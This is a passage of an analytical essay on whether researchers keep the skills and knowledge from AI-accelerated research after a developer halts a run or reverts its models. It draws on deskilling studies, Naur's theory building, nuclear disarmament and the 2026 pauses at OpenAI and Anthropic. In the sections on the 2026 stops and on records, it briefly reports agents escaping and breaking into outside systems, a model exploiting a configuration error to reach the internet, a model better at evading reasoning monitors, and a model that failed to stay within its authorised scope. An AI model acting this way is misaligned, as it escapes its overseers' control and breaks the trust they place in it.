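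A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The two periods involved different patients, though the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues allowed for age, sex and some other differences. Anything else that changed at the clinics that winter, such as a heavier workload, could have contributed. The doctors may also have lost attention more than skill. A doctor used to a machine that marks suspicious spots may look less carefully on a day without it, and might recover within a week if told. The study did not follow the doctors for long enough to show whether they recovered.

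Doctors also look for growths on a screen many times a day, which makes the task closer to riveting an aircraft than to planning an experiment. There is therefore no reason to expect researchers to lose skill at the same rate. But the study makes it harder to assume that years of experience protect people from losing skill. If it measured a real loss, the loss appeared within months, while the doctors were still doing colonoscopies, including some without AI.

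A company that halts a run needs different remedies for the two problems. Experienced staff who are out of practice know what good work looks like, but they need to practise. Staff who never learned need teaching, and the only people who can teach them may be those out-of-practice colleagues. The balance between the two groups is changing. At Anthropic, junior people made up 27 per cent of technical hires in early 2025 and 9 per cent more recently, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Hiring managers there now value autonomy and judgment more than specific technical expertise.

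Hiring a smaller share of juniors helps in the short run, because more of the new staff learned their trade before agents took it over. It is worse in the long run, because engineers have usually developed judgment through years of junior work. MacKenzie and Spinardi had the same worry about weapon designers. But Anthropic has tripled in size in a year and hired more technical staff overall, so the figures show a smaller share of juniors, not an end to junior hiring. It is also unknown whether people have to do junior work first to learn judgment.

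When AI began writing the first drafts of some documents at one law firm, its young lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. The firm tried to replace that practice by pairing them with senior lawyers to correct the AI's drafts together. HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* reports this example from Anthropic's interviews with 58 customers. The pairing resembles the way senior weapon designers reviewed the work of junior ones, but the firm has not yet given evidence of how well its junior lawyers learn.

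### Naur's theory of a program

The trials treat skill as something a person can apply to any program. Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, focused more on what programmers know about a particular program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers' main product is their own understanding of how the code deals with the problem it is meant to solve, rather than the code itself. He called this understanding a theory.

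Naur took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, someone has a theory if they can do a thing intelligently and can also explain it, answer questions about it and argue for it. Naur thought programmers with the theory of a program could do three things that other readers of the code could not:

1. They can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity in the world that it handles, and what the program leaves out.
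2. They can explain why each part is the way it is, including choices that rest on a feel for what is simpler or more natural.
3. When someone asks for a change, they can see what the new requirement has in common with what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

The third ability matters most for continuing research. Naur thought people could not write it down because it depends on noticing similarities, and no list of rules could cover every possible request.

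Naur's main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another machine. The second group had the full code with notes, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and the option of asking the first group for advice. When the first group reviewed the plans for the extension, they saw at once that several ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure and added patches that would have ruined its simplicity. They could suggest simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, when other programmers had taken over the compiler without that guidance, Naur found the original structure still visible but made useless by the additions.

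He concluded from this that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may still run for years, and its death shows only when someone wants a change and nobody can make it sensibly, as with the systems that the engineers interviewed by Shankar and colleagues were afraid to touch. Naur thought it "strictly impossible" to rebuild the theory from documents alone. He advised companies to throw away a dead program's code and let a new team solve the problem from the beginning, which he expected to cost no more than reviving the old program.

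Naur's description of the theory a program's builders have is more convincing than his claim that nobody else can acquire it. He argued from a few cases, and the claim is too strong. Programmers who never met the builders do maintain old software, often well. They change something, see what breaks and form their own theory, which may differ from the original and still be good enough. Similarly, PaperRepro recovered most of the unwritten decisions in its test papers through trial and error.

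When an AI system writes a program, it is unclear who has the theory of that program. Naur assumed that writing a program and coming to understand it were one activity, because in 1985 the same people always did both. A person supervising the AI might understand the program's purpose and main parts but not why a particular function works as it does. If the AI system has a theory of the program, or something that serves the same purpose, a developer that deletes the system loses that theory, as it would by breaking up a team of programmers.

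### The Bun port

The rewrite of Bun is an extreme case. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to port it, which means moving a program to a new setting while keeping its behaviour. The port came to 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is nearly 49,000 lines a day. To read every line once, the engineer would have had to read about a hundred lines a minute for eight hours a day, with no time left to direct the agents. So nobody can have understood the new code by reading all of it as it appeared. By Naur's standard, no human had formed a theory of most of it in the ordinary way, because no human had made the small decisions it contains.

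But a port is about the easiest job of this size to supervise. The old program defines what the new one should do, and its tests can check the result. The people who built Bun also had a theory of the original, and much of it still applies wherever the port keeps the original's structure. They would know what each part is for and why the work was divided that way. They would not know the details that are new to the port, but they could learn those one part at a time, whenever something needed changing.

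The port therefore shows that, with an original to compare against, one person can supervise far more code than they can read. An accelerated run would produce new methods that have no such original, and the staff would start with no theory of them.

*Echoes of AI* (Borg et al., 2025) tested whether developers can build on code that AI helped someone else write. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a small web application, with or without an AI assistant, and different developers then extended the results without AI. Those who inherited code written with AI took about as long as the others, and the quality of their work was about the same overall. This is evidence against the fear that such code is unusually hard for strangers to understand. However, the application was small enough for a person to read, and the developers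 who used AI had worked alongside an assistant rather than supervising agents. The experiment also did not test whether the first group understood the code they had written.

Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, judged partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Readable code would reduce Naur's problem. But the company also says that human review has become a bottleneck, so people may have time to understand a smaller share of the code even as it becomes clearer.

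### What supervisors might learn that others do not

The case for supervision starts with how many results supervisors see. A researcher who builds everything by hand may finish a few experiments in a month, while one who directs agents can see the results of many more, including failures. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, though the company also had much more computing power than before. Yi Tay attributed Reka's success largely to a strong prior sense of what works. If that sense comes mostly from seeing results, supervision might develop it faster than ordinary research does.

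Knowing which directions failed would also save work in any second attempt, just as knowing the American design saved work for the British and Soviet bomb programmes. Staff returning from an accelerated run would remember many of the choices and the general reasons for them.

Staff could also have asked the AI system for explanations. A researcher can question it in as much detail as they need for as long as the run lasts, whereas nobody could question the Los Alamos designers ten thousand times about the same bomb. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations seem to have learned about as much as those who worked alone. Once the run ended, staff would have only the explanations they had thought to ask for and whatever agent records survived.

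Supervisors also still make many of the important choices. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions in early 2026 when the researcher had chosen an unhelpful direction, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. But in a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice had been good, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. Researchers were evidently still contributing judgment that the models could not replace, and exercising it keeps them in practice. An accelerated run would take over more of these choices, so this argument would weaken as the loss of tacit knowledge became a more pressing concern.

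Engineers who delegate their work to AI can be compared to the heads of large university laboratories, many of whom have not run an experiment in years but still know their field well enough to direct others. But most of them ran experiments earlier in their careers, and because they now have students to do it, few have had to run one alone again.

The main difficulty with the optimistic case is that people have limited attention. At OpenAI's ratio, a person who did nothing but read would have about 19 minutes to follow each hour of an agent's work, and an agent can do much more in an hour than a person can. Supervisors would have to rely on summaries, which leave out details such as the length of the laser's electrical lead because nobody knows yet that they matter. Another Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore".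 This is only one person's remark, but it describes being present for the work without taking it in.

An AI system's explanation of why a method worked may be no better founded than the reasons engineers make up afterwards. A supervisor who has not tried to build the method has little chance of discovering that the explanation is wrong. Results can also easily seem obvious once people have read them. Staff could guard against this by writing down what they expect before each experiment finishes and checking how often they were right. This takes little time and would give them some of the feedback that practitioners get from their own mistakes.

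### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether people who supervised AI systems on frontier research can repeat that research without AI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for safety reasons. Those pauses did not test this either, because its researchers were still using agents every day in mid-August and much of the computing power went to work on other models.

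A project that Anthropic published in April 2026 suggests how someone could do it. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached roughly 23 per cent in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 per cent after a total of 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment.

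An experimenter could take a new problem of this kind, with no published solution, and assign researchers at random to four groups after testing what they can already do:

| Group | What its members do at first | Why include them |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors | Direct agents on the problem for several weeks | They stand for the staff of an accelerated run |
| Readers | Study the agents' records without directing them | They show what people can learn from the text |
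| Practitioners | Work on the problem by hand for the same time | They show what people learn by doing |
| Newcomers | Learn only the final score and the general idea | They show how much it helps to know that a solution exists |

The experimenter would then take away the agents, their code and all notes, give everyone the same time and computing power, and see how close each group came to the agents' score. If supervisors did much better than newcomers but no better than readers, a developer could rely on good records and would not need to worry much about who had watched the run. If practitioners did far better than supervisors, directing the work would be a poor substitute for doing it. An interview before the test would also be useful, because people who explained the method well but then could not carry it out would have little more than interactional expertise.

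A second, related task with no known solution would show whether people had learned how to find a method or only remembered the one the agents found. Adapting a method to a larger model would be a natural choice, because the agents' result in the original project did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Half of each group could take the tests immediately and the rest after six months of other work, to distinguish failing to learn a skill from forgetting it later.

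A developer that went back to a checkpoint would probably keep some older models, so the experimenter should also run a version in which everyone has an older agent. Supervisors might do well in that version even if they failed without an agent, because they have been practising how to direct one.

The experiment would be expensive. Researchers vary so much in ability that each group would need dozens of them for a reliable comparison, and those who now depend on agents may refuse to spend weeks without them. The experiment would also have to use problems small enough to repeat, so it would leave out the decisions that matter only at full scale. But a developer could start more cheaply by asking its staff to reproduce by hand a few results they got last month by supervising agents.

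## What would survive a halted AI project

A developer that stops an accelerated run and restores an earlier checkpoint loses only what was in the deleted weights and nowhere else. That could be most of the progress or very little.

### What remains with staff, in records and in older models

| Place | What would be left | What might be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The main results, the directions that failed, practice in directing agents | The skill to do the agents' part of the work |
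| Records | Code, configurations, experiment logs, agent transcripts | Reasons that no agent wrote out |
| Older models | Research ability from before the run | Any memory of the run |

People seem to learn less from a task when AI does it for them, so a researcher whose AI built a method might remember that it worked, and roughly how well, but not be able to build it themselves.

AI agents would leave unusually complete records. An engineer who tries twenty settings usually writes down only the one that worked, but an agent's transcript can include every command it ran and every result. If the early laser builders had kept records like these, the length of the capacitor lead would have been in them, but someone would still have had to find it among months of output that no one had had time to read.

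Transcripts are also better evidence of what an agent did than of why. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports OpenAI's finding that in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model can keep part of its reasoning out of the text, its transcripts may omit the real reasons for a choice, as engineers' notes often do.

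The older model would have no knowledge of the run, but it could search the archive far faster than the staff and do research itself. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it has released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer that went back to a model this capable could give it a list of what had worked.

A developer might be able to recover much of the deleted model from the archive. With the training code, the data and enough computing power, it could run the training again. If it had kept only the model's answers, it could train an older model on those, as in the distillation of DeepSeek's R1. Deleting weights is therefore a weak way to remove what a model has learned, unless the developer also restricts the records.

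### Working out an expert's rules from decisions

Decisions may contain clues to the reasons behind them, even when nobody wrote those reasons down. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could use such clues to state rules that experts follow but struggle to explain.

Cho and colleagues used excerpts from real online mathematics lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. Each excerpt ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors about how they handle mistakes and turned the answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the excerpts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. For comparison, they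 also had it write one guide without seeing any excerpts and another from the excerpts but limited to three steps.

They then tested the guides on mistakes that GPT-4o had not seen. First, GPT-4o wrote replies using each guide. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics wrote replies, most of them after reading one of the guides. GPT-4o scored all the replies from 0 to 10. For the novices' replies, the score was the average of two ratings, one for how useful the reply was and one for how caring it was.

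| Guide the novices read | Average distance behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| The model's, written without excerpts | 0.48 |
| The model's, from excerpts, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| The experts' own three steps | 0.43 |
| The model's, from excerpts, in any form | 0.09 ahead |

The unrestricted guide from the excerpts did significantly better than every other guide. It also did best when GPT-4o wrote the replies, scoring about a quarter of a point higher than the experts' own guide. At least in this task, the experts' decisions contained something useful that didn't come out in the interviews.

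It is less clear that the model had found the experts' rules. With its guide, GPT-4o's replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. A faithful description of what experts do should lead to replies about as good as theirs, so the score must partly depend on something else. The guide's advantage over the experts' version was clearest in how caring the replies sounded, and the differences in usefulness were not statistically significant. One step in the model's guide gave tutors the good but hardly deep advice to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the replies from novices who read this guide opened with a phrase such as "Good try", against about 40 per cent of those from novices who read the guide written without excerpts.

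Replies based on general tips for correcting students, taken from a college's website, scored about the same overall as replies based on the model's guide, although the guide's replies scored higher on usefulness. When the model could search all 420 training excerpts, the guide scored higher overall than such tips. Eight experienced tutors also rated some of the replies. They mostly agreed with GPT-4o about which were better, but agreed less on usefulness than on caring.

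Cho and colleagues argue that the model learned decision patterns instead of copying a style. Their evidence is that its guides were unreliable when it was given only one to three excerpts and improved when it was given more. But a model might also need several examples to pick up a style.

The method would be harder to use on AI research, where a decision about which experiment to run depends on months of earlier results and nobody may ever learn whether another choice would have been better. A tutor's reply depends on only a few lines of conversation, and another tutor can judge it at once. When Cho and colleagues repeated the exercise with an older and weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, its guides did not improve the replies. After a halt, the model reading the transcripts would also be weaker than the one that had made the decisions. A developer that wanted to keep this knowledge would do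 better to have its newest model write the guide before that model is deleted. PaperRepro's general lessons helped models larger than the one that wrote them, which suggests that such a guide can help other systems.

### A worked example

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an accelerated run produced 100 improvements to how the developer trains its models. The staff can state 30 of them. Another 50 exist only in saved code or transcripts that nobody has read closely. The last 20 existed only in the now-deleted weights, as a learned tendency to pick ideas worth trying.

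| What the developer does | Improvements left |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 |
| Reverts to the old weights | 80 |
| Also seals the records | 30 |
| Also disperses the staff for two years, at a monthly retention rate of 0.95 | About 9 |

The last row uses the retention formula from the factory studies. After 24 months, the share left is 0.95^24, or about 29 per cent, which is just under 9 of the 30 improvements. The result depends almost entirely on the monthly retention rate. At 0.85, fewer than one improvement would be left, at 0.97 about 14, and at 1 all 30.

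The main objection is that the staff could write down their 30 improvements on the first day. The retention rate measures a factory's productivity after a break, so it is a poor guide to whether people remember a fact. Someone who has written "rescale the queries and keys before multiplying them" can recover the improvement by reading the note two years later. Unless the developer also confiscates new notes and stops people from talking, the last row should be much closer to 30 than to 9.

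The objection is right about facts, but people can sometimes state an improvement without being able to use it. The British team that returned from Los Alamos could describe the bomb's components but still had to learn how to make many of them. Suppose 20 of the 30 improvements are facts that anyone competent can apply from a note, and the other 10 take practised judgment. Then dispersal leaves all 20 facts and about 3 of the others. The staff would also remember that the other 7 had worked, which would make them easier to find again.

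Counting the improvements also treats them all as equally valuable and the losses as final. If the records survive, the developer could recover some of the 20 improvements in the weights by repeating the training, so the second row might return to nearly 100 after some months of expensive computing. Sealing the records is usually reversible too, since whoever sealed them can open them again. In this example, sealing the records matters most because it removes the most improvements at once and blocks the easiest way to recover the others.

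### The stops of 2026

Two leading developers stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026, but neither carried out the kind of halt discussed here. OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when agents it was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. In the meantime, staff ran smaller training experiments, tightened the isolation of test environments and expanded monitoring.

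Little research stopped when OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, on 7 August after finding signs that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The researchers kept practising, mostly on other models. OpenAI reports that in the following week the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures imply that the total allocation fell by only about 2 per cent.

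OpenAI's second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that it was the second in three months. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and it covered internal use of the frontier models as well as their training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI still had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws. Staff who spent the pause on these tests probably gained more knowledge than they lost.

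OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization". There is no report that OpenAI deleted the model, and the company would have been free to use everything it had learned from it in GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released about seven weeks later, on 17 November.

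Anthropic's stop was longer. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, and no safety incident had prompted it. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expected them to offset part of the delay.

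Outsiders can't check most of this. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. The newsletter's author still believes the schedule changed, because the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October filing for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the meantime, Anthropic released two new models on 9 November.

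These stops show very little about forgetting, partly because they were too short. Even if everyone had stopped work completely and lost 5 per cent of their effective experience a month, the loss would have been about 2 per cent after 11 days and about 7 per cent after six weeks. Nobody could detect a change that small in a research team. The staff also stayed together and kept their records, and the developers did not go back to an older model and try to repeat the work.

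Anthropic's staff transfers might eventually be more informative. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable have moved to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. If they stay in their new roles for years, their old skills may fade. But they still work for the same company and can talk to the colleagues who took over their work, so this is a much milder disruption than breaking up a team.

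A longer stop is under discussion. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop training more advanced models. It cited Axios interviews with more than two dozen people. By early December, neither company had announced a general halt.

### Forgetting on purpose

The developers in 2026 meant to resume work, so they had no reason to discard what they knew. Governments that give up nuclear weapons may intend not to rebuild them, and Ritchie has asked what would make that decision hard to reverse.

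Ritchie starts from a scale of disarmament that earlier researchers proposed. It runs from a state that takes its bombs apart but keeps the components and factories, so it could rearm quickly, to one that gives up all its weapons and the means of producing them. Ritchie extends the scale because a state with nuclear power stations or submarine reactors would still find it easier to start again than a state without them. In principle, disarmament could therefore also restrict the civilian nuclear industry, though he does not say that it must.

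On this scale, deleting a model's weights is close to dismantling bombs but keeping the factory. Sealing the archive or closing the computing centres would go further. A developer that stopped frontier research but kept training ordinary commercial models would be like the state with nuclear power stations, because it would still have people, software and computers it could use to start again.

Ritchie separates a state's capacity to rearm, which includes materials and facilities as well as expertise, from its intention to do so, which depends on what people think the weapons are for. He also argues that a weapons complex lasts only while people keep funding and repairing it. If its supporters lose interest, it starts to deteriorate and becomes harder to rebuild. In AI, by contrast, investors and customers would still want better models after a halt, so a developer could lose a good deal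 of capacity while the pressure to rebuild it stayed strong.

No process can guarantee that a state will never rearm, and Ritchie thinks a state willing to make any sacrifice to do so would probably succeed. He therefore prefers to aim for adequate rather than total irreversibility. This goal is more modest than uninvention, and it also suits AI better. A halt that increased the time needed to repeat a training run from two months to two years might be useful even if the staff could eventually do it.

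No long-established nuclear power has disarmed, but Ritchie says South Africa comes close. It secretly built six bombs, took them apart in 1990 and 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. By the time President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, officials had destroyed the design documents. In the worked example's terms, South Africa had got rid of its products and most of its written records.

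South Africa also kept its enriched uranium, which had been the hardest part to make. Its bombs used the gun design, the simpler of the two that the Americans developed during the Second World War. Shredding the papers did not erase what the engineers who wrote them remembered. Their skills may well have faded in the decades since, but no one has tested whether they could build another bomb. South Africa has stayed disarmed, but its wish to remain so explains this at least as well as any loss of knowledge.

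Destroying the documents also made it harder for South Africa to prove that it had disarmed. Some outsiders at first doubted that the government had declared all its uranium. International inspectors eventually accepted its account, but they had to rely on the production records that survived. Even a thorough search could not have proved that nobody had kept a copy of a design.

A developer that wanted to erase what it learned from an accelerated run would have the same problem. Deleting the transcripts would make the run harder to repeat, but it would also destroy the best evidence of what the systems had done, including any attempt to escape or hide their work. METR, which investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, could not do that kind of investigation without records. Giving sealed copies to an outside body would preserve the evidence, but someone could later open them and use them to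 repeat the run.

### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some people want governments to stop certain AI research before it produces knowledge that a developer might later wish to forget. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to prevent the early development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that nobody exceeds the limit. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

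The research ban matters because limits on computing power would weaken as methods improved. If researchers learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a once-safe limit might no longer be safe. Over a long ban, the skills for frontier research might also decay, as MacKenzie and Spinardi expected for bomb design. Smaller training runs would keep many of those skills in use, however.

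Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If China refused a deal, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without falling behind. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that developers can build it safely.

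The companies' own proposals would restrict people much less. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that developers agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure could be how well a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). But each company tests this on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the result. Staff could also keep inventing better methods while their models stayed under the limit, so their know-how would grow during the slowdown.

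Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei has recommended 60 to 90 days, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Such a wait does not require anyone to forget anything either. It might even help preserve human skill a little, if staff used the time to understand the new model's methods before asking it for more.

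The usual objection to such limits is that somebody will ignore them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. To address this, the draft agreement includes China and provides for compliance checks. That could work for large training runs, which need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. It would work less well for research, since a few people can test an idea on a small cluster or just discuss it.

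Deciding which research a ban should cover is also hard. Anthropic's waiting period exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and techtrenches.dev criticizes it because the company itself decides which work qualifies. A better way to find errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make models safer or more capable. Outside inspectors could make the decisions more consistent, but they would need to know the field well, and many people with that knowledge have worked for the companies they would inspect.

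To enforce a research ban strictly, governments would have to control what people publish and perhaps whom they work with. The United States did something similar in 1946, when it passed a law that kept nuclear information even from the British scientists who had helped to produce it. But weapon designers worked in a few government laboratories and accepted secrecy as part of the job. AI researchers work for private companies and universities in many countries, and in California an employer can't stop them from joining a rival. Keeping former colleagues apart so that their shared skills would fade would restrict their freedom much more than limiting the size of a training run. The worked example suggests that it might also achieve little if they had taken notes.

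A ban could also reduce safety expertise, because many people learn how advanced models go wrong by training and testing them. If those people left the field, a government that later lifted the ban would have fewer experts to tell it whether a new system was safe. The American weapons laboratories worried about a similar loss of expertise after 1992, when they had to judge warheads without new tests.

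But a slowdown need not have this effect. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, and Anthropic used its delay to assign more people to safety work. Existing models would also give researchers plenty to study for some years. The risk would grow if a ban lasted for decades. Most researchers would never have worked on a frontier model, and those who had might have retired by the time anyone wanted to build one again.
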